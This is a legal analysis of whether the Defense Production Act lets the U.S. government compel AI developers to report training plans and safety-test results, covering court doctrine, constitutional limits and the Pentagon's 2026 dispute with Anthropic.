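A court ruling is stronger than past practice because someone has argued the other side. The judge has to decide whether a particular demand falls within the statute and give reasons, which later courts can apply to new demands. A court of appeals ruling binds the lower courts in its circuit, and a Supreme Court ruling binds all lower courts. Past practice isn't binding, so an AI developer that refused to answer in 2024 could have raised every objection to the statute's reach for the first time, and the government could not have replied that the 1,000 recipients of the microelectronics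 survey had waived those objections.

The lack of a precedent does not make a demand unlawful. The 2011 telecommunications survey was new when the government sent it, and section 705 does not limit officials to questions asked before. Baker argued in 2021 that the government should test the limits of section 705 on AI before it urgently needed the answers. He preferred to have Congress fix any overreach than leave it to litigation.

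## How a court would read the statute

No court appears to have ruled on the AI reporting requirement. The 2023 AI order lasted less than fifteen months, the proposed rule never took effect, and the companies that received the survey seem to have answered it without suing. Rozenshtein mentioned no such ruling when he examined the Act's reach over AI in February 2026. Any account of how judges would have read the statute is therefore a reconstruction, though Supreme Court rulings provide plenty to base it on.

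Much depends on what the government demands. It could send selected developers a single survey about their training plans, computing clusters and security, or it could permanently require every company above a threshold to file quarterly reports that include safety test results. The January 2024 survey had features of both, because BIS sent it only once but also asked for red-team results.

### Who could sue, and when

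Only someone the requirement injures can challenge it in federal court. A developer or cloud company that had to report would qualify, and a trade association could probably sue on behalf of such a member. The think tanks and state attorneys general who objected in public would have struggled to show an injury, since the requirement placed no burden on them.

The natural defendant is the Secretary of Commerce. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside agency action that exceeds the agency's authority or lacks a reasoned explanation. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" under the APA, and in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that when a statute leaves a decision to the President's discretion, courts will not review how he exercised it. Section 705 gives its power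 to the President "in his discretion", so government lawyers would surely cite both cases.

A company would have two good answers if the government argued that courts could not review the reporting requirement. First, BIS sent the survey and wrote the proposed rule. Lower courts have disagreed about whether an agency using power delegated by the President shares the President's immunity from APA review, but an agency that writes binding regulations in its own name has a weak claim to it. Second, judges can decide how far a discretionary power extends without second-guessing its use within those limits. In the 2026 tariff case, the government argued that the President's declaration of an emergency was unreviewable, but the Supreme Court still decided whether the emergency statute covered tariffs.

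A court would not have heard a challenge to the September 2024 proposal, because a proposed rule binds nobody. Companies could have challenged a final rule at once. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let drug companies contest a labeling rule before the government enforced it, because they would otherwise have had to choose between costly compliance and the risk of penalties.

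A single survey is a harder case. The government could argue that a recipient should wait to object until BIS issues a subpoena and asks a court to enforce it. The recipient could reply that willfully ignoring the survey is already a crime.

Rozenshtein relays Bullock's suggestion that a company formally ordered to supply a product under the Act would comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. The tactic suits reporting less well, because a court cannot undo what officials have learned from a company's answers. A developer that objected to the questions would therefore want a ruling before the deadline. Afterwards, it could mainly ask for its answers to be returned or destroyed, which is all a suit over the 2024 survey could achieve now.

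### What section 709 leaves of judicial review

Section 709 of the DPA, headed *Public participation in rulemaking* in the U.S. Code, exempts regulations under the Act from sections 551 to 559 of title 5, the part of the APA that covers agency procedure. An agency must instead publish its regulation in the Federal Register, take comments for at least 30 days, consider all of them and publish written responses with the final version. It can postpone these steps for a temporary regulation in "urgent and compelling circumstances". BIS gave the public the 30-day minimum to comment on its AI proposal.

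The APA's judicial review provisions are sections 701 to 706 of the same title, and section 709 does not mention them. The history of section 709 makes the omission look deliberate. Before 1992, the Act excluded all "functions exercised" under it from all but one section of the APA. Congress replaced that wording with the present exemption, which covers only regulations and only the procedural sections. The U.S. Code also lists a section of the Act on "liability for compliance with invalid regulations", which would have little purpose if courts could not find a regulation invalid. No leading case seems to settle the point, but a judge would probably conclude that ordinary review applies.

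The quarterly rule could have failed ordinary judicial review even if BIS had the power to issue it. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. BIS's notice had left out emergency preparedness, so government lawyers could not have used that reason in court to defend the questions about biological weapons. Judges can also send a rule back to the agency if it misunderstood what the law required, as BIS did when it treated its open-ended category as mandatory under the 2023 AI order. BIS could have fixed both problems in a final rule, and section 709 would have required it to respond to the trade groups that wanted annual reports.

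A one-time questionnaire is not a regulation, so section 709 requires no comment period for it. The exemption from the APA's procedural sections also covers only regulations, which leaves the questionnaire subject to section 555 of title 5. That section forbids agencies to demand a report "except as authorized by law". The dispute therefore still depends on the meaning of section 705.

### Youngstown: the President without Congress

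The leading case on presidential commands to private industry is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which arose during the Korean War. The steelworkers' union had called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before it was due to begin, President Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer. A district court ruled for them on April 30, and the Supreme Court affirmed 6–3 on June 2, 55 days after the seizure.

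Justice Black wrote for the Court that the President's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". The government did not claim that a statute authorized the seizure. The DPA then contained a procedure for taking property, but government lawyers called it too cumbersome for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had voted down seizure as a way of settling labor disputes. Black also rejected Truman's reliance on his role as commander in chief, because he thought that keeping labor disputes from stopping production was a job for lawmakers.

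Later courts have relied more on Justice Jackson's concurrence, which sorts presidential actions by what Congress has done. As Open Casebook quotes it, the President's authority is "at its maximum" when Congress has authorized the action and "at its lowest ebb" when he defies Congress's will. When Congress has been silent, he acts in a "zone of twilight" between the two.

Unlike Truman's order seizing the steel mills, the 2023 AI order invoked a statute. If section 705 covers the reports, the President acted with his authority at its strongest. If it does not, the government has almost no other legal basis for requiring them. In *Youngstown*, the Court refused to let Truman take over the mills on his own authority during the Korean War, so a peacetime duty to file reports could hardly rest on that authority alone. Both versions of the requirement therefore depend on what the statute means.

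Justice Clark argued in his concurrence that presidents had considerable emergency power, but not when Congress had "laid down specific procedures" for the kind of crisis at hand. Section 705 has its own procedure, which requires officials to check the scope of an inquiry and the existing data before they begin. A company could therefore use Clark's reasoning against a permanent rule if BIS did not repeat those two checks for each quarter's questions.

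### Loper Bright: no deference to the agency

Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on June 28, 2024, five months after BIS sent out the AI survey and about eleven weeks before BIS proposed quarterly reporting.

*Loper Bright* also involved the Commerce Department, though not BIS. Commercial fishing companies objected to a rule that made them pay for the government-required observers who monitored their catch, according to ELR's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). They argued that the fisheries statute did not let the agency charge them. Six Justices held that the APA requires courts to use their own independent judgment about whether an agency has stayed within its authority. SCOTUSblog's *Loper Bright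 Enterprises v. Raimondo* adds that they also held that ambiguity alone is no reason to defer. The executive branch's views still deserve respect. They may "inform" a court's judgment but not replace it, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Loper Bright Relentless Summary* (2024).

BIS would have had a decent reply, because the Court also recognized that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion on purpose, and cited "appropriate" as an example of a word that does so. Section 705 uses that word and adds "in his discretion". Judges would still have to decide the limits of the power themselves, but they would let officials choose within those limits.

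A court using this approach would treat the two versions of the requirement differently. It would probably defer to BIS on whether the agency needs to know a cluster's network speed, because that is a matter of judgment within the Act's limits. It would decide for itself whether test results on biological weapons help to administer the Act, because that question concerns the limits themselves. In doing so, it would fully consider the critics' argument that the Act exists to obtain goods, with no presumption in BIS's favor.

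*Loper Bright* also gives most weight to readings that officials adopted early and kept. That supports the single survey, which follows four decades of practice, but not the standing duty, which BIS first defended in September 2024.

### Major questions: West Virginia v. EPA and the tariffs

Under the major questions doctrine, courts want clear authorization from Congress before they accept that an agency has a power of vast economic or political significance. A Supreme Court majority first used the doctrine's name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency had set carbon limits for existing power plants on the assumption that utilities would shift from coal to gas, wind and solar. It relied on a provision of the Clean Air Act that let it identify the "best system of emission reduction". Six Justices held that this provision was not clear enough authorization.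 Its words could perhaps be read EPA's way, but the agency was using a little-used provision to claim power to restructure a national industry, and Congress had repeatedly declined to enact such a program itself.

The doctrine came up in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a president's emergency powers. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs in response, including a duty of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. Trump relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in an emergency.

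In the tariff case, decided on February 20, 2026, six Justices held that the statute at issue does not authorize tariffs. Of the six, only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson used ordinary interpretation and thought the doctrine unnecessary. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes a Court split into three camps, and Lawfare argues that the lack of a majority for the doctrine will shape the ruling's effect on later cases. *West Virginia v. EPA* is still binding precedent for agencies, but how the doctrine works when a president acts for national security is unsettled.

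### Is a duty to report a major power?

Judged by cost, the reporting requirement is plainly not a major question. Roberts compared the tariffs, which the government expected to cut the deficit by $4 trillion, with earlier major questions cases about $430 billion in student loans and an eviction ban worth nearly $50 billion. BIS expected quarterly reporting to take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, which would cost about $290,000 at the rate of about $58 an hour behind its estimate for ordinary surveys.

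The earlier cases also mostly involved agencies that changed what people could do or what they owed. The subjects were vaccination for 84 million workers, rent, debts and the country's mix of power plants. A developer that filed its reports, by contrast, could train and release any model it chose.

The closest thing to an exception is *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), which concerned a duty to file information. A statute required telephone companies to file their rates with the Federal Communications Commission and let the commission "modify" the requirement. The Court ruled that the commission could not exempt most companies altogether, because filing was central to regulating the industry. But companies legally had to charge the rates they filed, whereas an AI developer's report would not have bound the developer to anything.

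Critics have a better argument against the underlying reading of section 705 than against the first use of the power. If the section lets officials require safety reports from any company whose product an attacker might misuse, it covers makers of chemicals, drugs, cars and software, and the reports can continue indefinitely. In the tariff case, Roberts stressed that the President claimed power to impose tariffs on any product, at any rate, for any length of time. A court would also consider political significance, and the oversight of advanced AI was already a national dispute in 2024.

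Opponents of the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2024 rule on climate disclosures similarly argued that compulsory disclosure can be used to steer an industry. The commission stopped defending the rule in March 2025, before any court had decided that point. A judge would probably not treat a questionnaire about training plans as a major question. The quarterly reporting duty comes closer, and would become one if officials began using the reports to decide which models could be released. Mark and Scher expect the doctrine to require new legislation for a system in which developers need approval before release.

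### Is section 705 clear enough?

Even if a court did call the requirement major, the government would still win by showing that Congress had clearly authorized it. The text of section 705 supports that argument much better than the text in the tariff case did. The emergency statute never mentions tariffs or duties, and Roberts noted that the President's claim rested on two words "separated by 16 others". The first sentence of section 705 states that the President may "require such reports", and collecting information is the section's main subject.

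The tariff ruling helps the government in another way. In 1976 the Court let President Ford charge fees on imported oil under a trade law that allowed him to take such action "as he deems necessary". The six Justices in the 2026 majority distinguished that case partly because the emergency statute has no such "sweeping, discretion-conferring language", but Section 705 does have it. Rozenshtein also thinks it matters that the DPA is openly a statute for directing the economy, though he finds the government's position weaker the further a demand strays from established uses.

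The critics can point to *West Virginia v. EPA*. EPA had the power to limit emissions from power plants, but it lost because it used that power to do something else. Critics can likewise argue that Congress clearly authorized compulsory reports but not safety oversight of a new technology, and that a court should require clear authorization for that oversight. Section 705's limit to the Act's "enforcement" or "administration" would then count heavily against the safety tests.

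The tariff ruling also weakens two arguments the government might make. The majority rejected the claim that a president who may block imports must also be able to take the milder step of taxing them, because a tariff differs in kind from an embargo. So the government could not easily argue that the Act's power to allocate a company's goods includes a milder power to monitor their safety. The majority also gave little weight to the fact that Congress had reenacted the phrase "regulate importation" after one lower court had read it to permit tariffs. It required a settled judicial consensus before it would assume that Congress had adopted a reading. No court has interpreted section 705 to cover safety reports, so the Act's many renewals are weak evidence that Congress adopted that interpretation.

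Justice Kavanaugh's dissent (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026) lists four considerations that courts have used to decide whether a general statute gives clear authorization. He notes that Gorsuch and Barrett had identified the same four in earlier cases, so the list has support on both sides of the tariff dispute. Applying it to the AI requirement shows quite a sharp difference between the two versions.

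| Consideration | Single survey | Permanent quarterly duty with safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a new use of an old text? | No. BIS has run such surveys for four decades | Largely. Korean War agencies required regular filings, but not about how customers might misuse a product |
| Have officials read the text this way before? | Yes, consistently | No |
| Does it fit the agency's mission? | Yes. BIS assesses industries | In part. BIS knows supply chains and export risks, but it does not regulate product safety |
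| How plain is the wording? | Plain, since the Act mentions "industry studies" | Plain about reports, doubtful about safety |

### Would national security change the test?

Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, also argued that the major questions doctrine does not apply to national security or foreign policy. In those fields, he wrote, Congress usually means to give presidents broad discretion, so courts should read the statute as written. Gorsuch would make an exception only where the President has constitutional power of his own. Roberts accepted that Congress may want flexibility in national security but rejected an exception for tariffs or for emergency statutes: "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine."

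These positions would help BIS if a court saw AI reporting as a national security measure. The three dissenters would then not apply the doctrine, and Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson have long criticized it, so at most three Justices would be inclined to use it against the reporting requirement.

But the AI requirement fits the exception poorly. Kavanaugh relied heavily on the tariffs' role in foreign negotiations, and pointed out that they did not apply to goods produced in America. The AI requirement applied to American companies making products at home, mostly for civilian customers. *Youngstown* also concerned domestic industry, and the Court rejected the seizure despite the government's appeal to national defense. BIS's arguments about foreign theft of model weights are the closest to foreign affairs, while those about reliability and amateur bomb-makers seem more like arguments for domestic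 regulation.

The government could lose even if the court did not apply the major questions doctrine. Kagan's concurrence in the tariff case relied on the novelty of the President's claim and common sense about what Congress usually delegates. Gorsuch remarked that this looked a lot like the doctrine under another name. A justice who never invoked the doctrine could still find it odd that Congress had put an AI safety regime into a law about industrial capacity.

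### Which version is safer

The single survey is legally much safer. The 2003 sentence expressly authorizes industry studies, so the government wouldn't need to win an argument about deference or national security. It would have to show that AI developers belong to the industrial base and that each question helps assess their support for national defense. A court would very likely accept questions about training plans and computing clusters, and probably questions about security as well. It would consider objections under the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments separately.

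The government could also win on the quarterly duty, but only if a court accepted several contested readings of the Act. If the court rejected one of them, it could strike down a large part of the rule. The government is most likely to lose on the biological weapons questions. A judge could strike out those questions and leave the notifications about training runs and clusters in place, if BIS had shown that it would want the rest of the rule without the questions.

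The permanent quarterly duty would also be more likely to end up in court than a one-time questionnaire, because a developer that objects to reporting would have to do it every three months instead of once.

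## Constitutional limits on compelled reports

A reporting duty that Congress clearly authorized could still violate the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches. The Fifth bars the government from forcing people to incriminate themselves and from taking property without compensation. The First protects speech, including the right not to speak. The Supreme Court has never decided how any of these amendments applies to section 705, so the tests come from its rulings on other laws.

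Suppose BIS, as the 2023 AI order did, requires a developer to report in writing the results of testing whether a new model helps untrained people make a dangerous pathogen. The developer could object under all three amendments, but its chances of success would vary greatly among them.

### Searches: a written report or an inspection

Officials normally need a warrant, based on probable cause, to search private property. The Supreme Court has long been more lenient about demands for business records, because the company finds the documents itself and no officer enters its premises. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the Labor Department wanted newspaper publishers' records to see whether the publishers were obeying the federal minimum wage law. The publishers objected that the law might not cover them. The Court held that the department did not need probable cause and could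 use a subpoena to find out whether the law applied.

*United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), decided seven months before Congress passed the DPA, concerned reports that the government required companies to write. The Federal Trade Commission had told salt producers to explain how they were complying with an earlier order against price-fixing. Justice Jackson wrote that such a demand is valid if it is within the agency's authority, it is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. He added that an agency may ask just because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law.

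The demand for pathogen tests easily meets the last two conditions, since it names a particular kind of test and the results bear directly on the threat that officials want to study. To challenge it, the developer would therefore have to argue that BIS lacked authority, which is the same question as in the statutory dispute. BIS's open-ended category for other safety information might be too indefinite, unless the questions BIS sent were more specific.

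The proposed rule would also have required companies to report without first receiving a subpoena or a survey. The closest precedent is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Court upheld a standing duty on banks to report large cash transactions. It found the required information limited and sufficiently related to Congress's goals. Banks still file these reports, so the Fourth Amendment is not much of an obstacle to a permanent reporting duty in itself.

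Section 705 also lets the government inspect "premises or property", and physical inspections may require a warrant. BIS might one day want to send its own staff into a developer's offices to test a model on the company's machines. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter the back rooms of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm whose owner had turned them away. A judge could issue the warrant without any suspected violation if the visit followed a neutral inspection plan.

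In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), five Justices struck down a city ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. Owners who refused could be jailed for up to six months, and they could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. The Court noted that an administrative subpoena would usually solve the problem, because a hotel could ask a judge to cancel it. The city argued that hotels were a "closely regulated" industry with little expectation of privacy, but the Court had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Frontier AI development is far from being recognized as another.

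A company could also try to use *Patel* against an ordinary survey, because willfully ignoring one is a crime even if BIS never issues a subpoena. Its argument would be weaker than that of the hotel owners, who had to decide whether to comply while an officer stood at the desk. A developer with 30 days to answer has time to ask a court to block the demand.

### Self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment protects people from being forced to testify against themselves in criminal cases, but the Supreme Court has held since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations cannot claim this privilege. A developer organized as a company therefore could not use it to withhold the pathogen results, even if they showed, for example, that its staff had handled a restricted toxin without a permit.

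Employees who hold a company's records cannot refuse to produce them on Fifth Amendment grounds either. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that the president of two small companies had to produce their records even if the records incriminated him. Prosecutors could use the documents but could not tell the jury that he had handed them over.

An individual has more protection when officials want testimony. Section 705 allows the government to question people under oath, but a tester who feared prosecution could refuse to answer. A 1970 law removed section 705's immunity clause and created a general procedure for federal witnesses. Under that procedure, the government can compel a person to answer, but prosecutors may not use the answers or anything derived from them against that person.

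The privilege against self-incrimination is narrower for records that the law requires people to keep. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), wartime price officials subpoenaed a fruit wholesaler's sales records and prosecuted him for making customers buy goods they did not want. The Court ruled against him 5–4, reasoning that records kept under a valid regulation have a public character. Korean War price officials could rely on the decision too. Twenty years later, in *Marchetti v. United States*, the Court refused to apply it to a gambler who had to register for a federal betting tax, partly because the law was aimed at people who were mostly committing crimes.

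*Shapiro* would seldom matter for AI developers, because nearly all of them are companies, which have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. Its rule for records that the law requires people to keep would also apply poorly to red-team results, because the tests were voluntary.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data so that it could sell its pesticides. The agency wanted to publish some of the data and use some of it to evaluate competitors' products.

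The Court held that whether disclosure was a taking depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted the data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the pesticide statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those data could be a taking. From October 1978, companies had notice under the statute that the agency might disclose their data. Monsanto still submitted data to get permission to sell its pesticides, and the Court held that disclosing those data was not a taking. Even for data from the protected years, Monsanto could not block disclosure and could only sue for compensation afterwards.

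A report to BIS under section 705 most resembles the data Monsanto submitted from 1972 to 1978, because the Defense Production Act promises confidentiality to any company that asks for it. The developer's position is stronger than Monsanto's in that it would have no choice about reporting and would get no license in return. But giving the results to BIS would probably not by itself be a taking, because the developer would still have its secret. It would have a claim only if officials published the results or passed them to a competitor.

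The government could answer that section 705 has always let the President lift confidentiality for national defense. A similar exception helped Oregon defend a law that requires drug manufacturers to report pricing information. The state can publish even trade secrets from those reports if it decides that the public interest requires it. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected the industry's claim that the whole law was a taking. One judge dissented on free speech but agreed on the takings claim, because the long-standing exception made it unreasonable to expect absolute secrecy.

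PhRMA (2026), the drug manufacturers' trade association, asked the Supreme Court in February to review the decision, arguing that under its reasoning a manufacturer could never bring a takings claim. Oregon replied in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that the lower court had decided only that the possibility of future disclosure did not, on its own, invalidate the law. An AI developer could also point out that "contrary to the interest of the national defense" is a much narrower exception than "the public interest".

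Other courts have been more protective. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish them. Tobacco companies, like AI developers, had to hand over information about a product that might hurt people, but Massachusetts did not promise them confidentiality comparable to section 705's.

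The pathogen results would be a weak basis for a takings claim even if BIS published them. Under *Monsanto*, the Takings Clause protects the advantage that a trade secret gives its owner over competitors. The Court said in a footnote that if published data revealed a product's harmful effects and customers stopped buying it, that loss would not be a taking of a trade secret. A developer would therefore have difficulty claiming a taking if its sales fell because the public learned that its model was dangerous. It would have a better claim over its training plans, computing capacity or details of its testing methods, which rivals could copy.

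### Keeping the reports secret

Compensation years later does little for a company whose secrets have leaked. In its October 2024 comment on the proposed rule, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked BIS to keep the reports confidential, store them securely and exempt them from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which the public can request government records.

Section 705 already covers most of the request for confidentiality. Only Congress can create a new FOIA exemption, so BIS could not do it by regulation, but it probably would not need to. FOIA lets agencies withhold information that another statute requires them to keep secret, and section 705's wording makes it a strong candidate for such a statute. A separate exemption covers confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information qualifies if its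 owner normally keeps it private, at least where the government has promised privacy. The owner does not have to prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Red-team reports that a developer has never published would easily qualify.

The Chamber's security argument was stronger. Section 705 does not specify how agencies must protect confidential information from hackers, and companies would have sent their first notifications by email. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China broke into Commerce Secretary Raimondo's email account.

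If the reports were kept completely secret, outsiders could not check whether officials understood or acted on them. A published summary would help only a little, because it would cover so few developers.

### The tests for compelled speech

Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights. A written report is much more clearly speech, because employees write it for human readers. How strictly a court would review the demand for a report depends on the kind of speech involved.

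A law that makes someone deliver a particular message normally faces strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Laws about commercial speech, such as advertising, face an intermediate test from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

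The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose this. Under this test, the government may compel a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to the government's interest and not unduly burdensome.

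*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) narrowed this test. California had required clinics that opposed abortion to post notices about state-funded abortions. Five Justices refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notices were not about the clinics' own services and abortion was a controversial topic. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, report that some judges have since found that a scientific dispute can also make a required statement controversial, as in cases about cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate.

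### Which disclosure laws have survived

Most of the recent cases come from the Ninth Circuit, which covers San Francisco, where several leading AI developers are based. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court considered a California law that required social media companies to report to the state twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and other categories of content. California called this a transparency measure about a product. The court held that the reports would reveal companies' opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics", so they were not commercial speech and the law probably failed strict scrutiny. It left open whether the state could require companies to submit their terms of service or explain how they enforced them, without asking about particular categories of content.

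In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a rule that required online businesses to report the risk that children would see harmful content and to plan how to reduce it. One passage in the ruling helps the Bureau of Industry and Security. The court wrote that requiring businesses to measure and disclose "certain types of risks" from their services might be acceptable, but that this rule was a problem because the risk in question was exposure to disfavored speech.

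The Ninth Circuit has since been more lenient toward laws that require factual reports. According to Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, a commentary on the Oregon drug case, the court now applies strict scrutiny to government reporting requirements only if they compel a political or ideological statement. On November 9, 2026, a divided panel issued a mixed ruling on California's climate disclosure laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains that companies must report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, because these are facts relevant to investors. They probably cannot be made to report the emissions of independent suppliers and customers, or to publish subjective predictions about climate risk. The ruling can still be appealed.

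xAI, the company that develops the Grok models, has brought the first major test of an AI disclosure law. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's complaint that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

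Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI products. He doubted that *Zauderer* applied to a law so far removed from misleading advertising, and applied intermediate scrutiny instead. Under that test, he found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). xAI appealed. The judges seemed skeptical of its case at the November 18 hearing (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*), and the court had not ruled by November 28.

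The table shows where these laws stood in late 2026.

| Law | What companies disclose | Who sees it | Test the court used | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California social media reports | Definitions and handling of contested content | The public | Strict | Court blocked those parts in 2024 |
| California children's design code | Risk that children see harmful content | State officials | Strict | Court blocked the reports in 2024 |
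| Oregon drug price reports | Product and pricing information | State officials, and the public except for most trade secrets | Intermediate | Court upheld it in 2025 |
| California climate law, own emissions | Emissions from operations and purchased energy | The public | Intermediate | In force |
| California climate law, others' emissions | Emissions of suppliers and customers | The public | Strict | Probably unconstitutional |
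| California climate risk reports | Predicted effects on the business | The public | Strict | Probably unconstitutional |
| California AI training data law | Summaries of training data | The public | Intermediate | In force, appeal pending |

### Does confidentiality change the speech question?

All but two of these laws put the whole report before the public, whereas BIS would have kept developers' answers secret. In the children's case, California argued that the First Amendment did not apply because the reports stayed confidential. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, citing *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state confidential lists of their major donors. The state had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the lists online and hardly used them in its investigations. Americans for Prosperity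 Foundation later asked BIS to withdraw the AI rule.

That case was about donors, who might face harassment if their names got out, and a developer's test results carry no similar risk. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. has been much more relaxed about confidential filings by businesses. *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011) concerned a rule that makes large investment managers report their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter. The court compared the filing to the many routine disclosures that the government needs in order to operate. It rejected the challenge to the filing and said it was too early to decide the challenge to any later publication. A developer could sue in either California or Washington, D.C., and would surely prefer California.

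Confidentiality also creates a problem for the government. Courts usually review compelled commercial disclosures leniently because the information helps customers or investors, but a secret report helps neither. A developer could argue that its report to BIS is not commercial speech and that strict scrutiny applies. The best answer is the one from Washington, that a factual filing with a regulator is an ordinary part of government. If every such filing needed a compelling justification, companies could challenge tax forms and every BIS survey since the 1980s on the same ground.

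On balance, secrecy should help BIS. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges are warier of disclosures that make a company tell the public its own product is harmful, and a confidential report would not make a developer tell its customers anything. In the children's case, the Ninth Circuit said that secrecy made the law less burdensome but also less useful for informing the public. BIS would not face the second problem because its stated purpose was to inform defense officials.

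The wording of the demand would matter at least as much. If a developer gave 50 volunteers the model and 50 others only a search engine, the number in each group who completed a laboratory protocol would be a fact about the company's own product, much like a factory's emissions. An essay on how terrorists might use the model over the next five years would be closer to the climate predictions that the Ninth Circuit rejected. The 2023 AI order's computation threshold also helped, because it did not make a developer declare its own model dangerous.

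A court would therefore probably uphold a confidential demand for the pathogen results, whether it treated the report as a routine filing or applied the intermediate test. Under strict scrutiny, the government could show a compelling interest in preventing biological attacks but would struggle to show that no less restrictive measure would work. A developer could point to the August 2024 agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily let a federal institute test their models. The government would have to reply that voluntary testing provides no information about companies that decline it.

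## From reports to orders in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Some critics of the 2023 AI order, including NTU, feared that compulsory reports would lead to government control of AI companies. In February 2026, thirteen months after President Trump revoked the order, his administration threatened to use the DPA much more forcefully than President Biden had. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon might compel it to supply its Claude models without the company's limits on military use.

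### The ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical way to enforce these terms, because it could not see what the military asked Claude or change a model once the military had it.

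In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to put similar wording in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that AI allowed forms of monitoring that existing law "was not written to address".

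Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The disagreement was therefore mostly about who should decide. Under the Pentagon's wording, the law would be the only limit, and the government would usually interpret it. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law permitted more.

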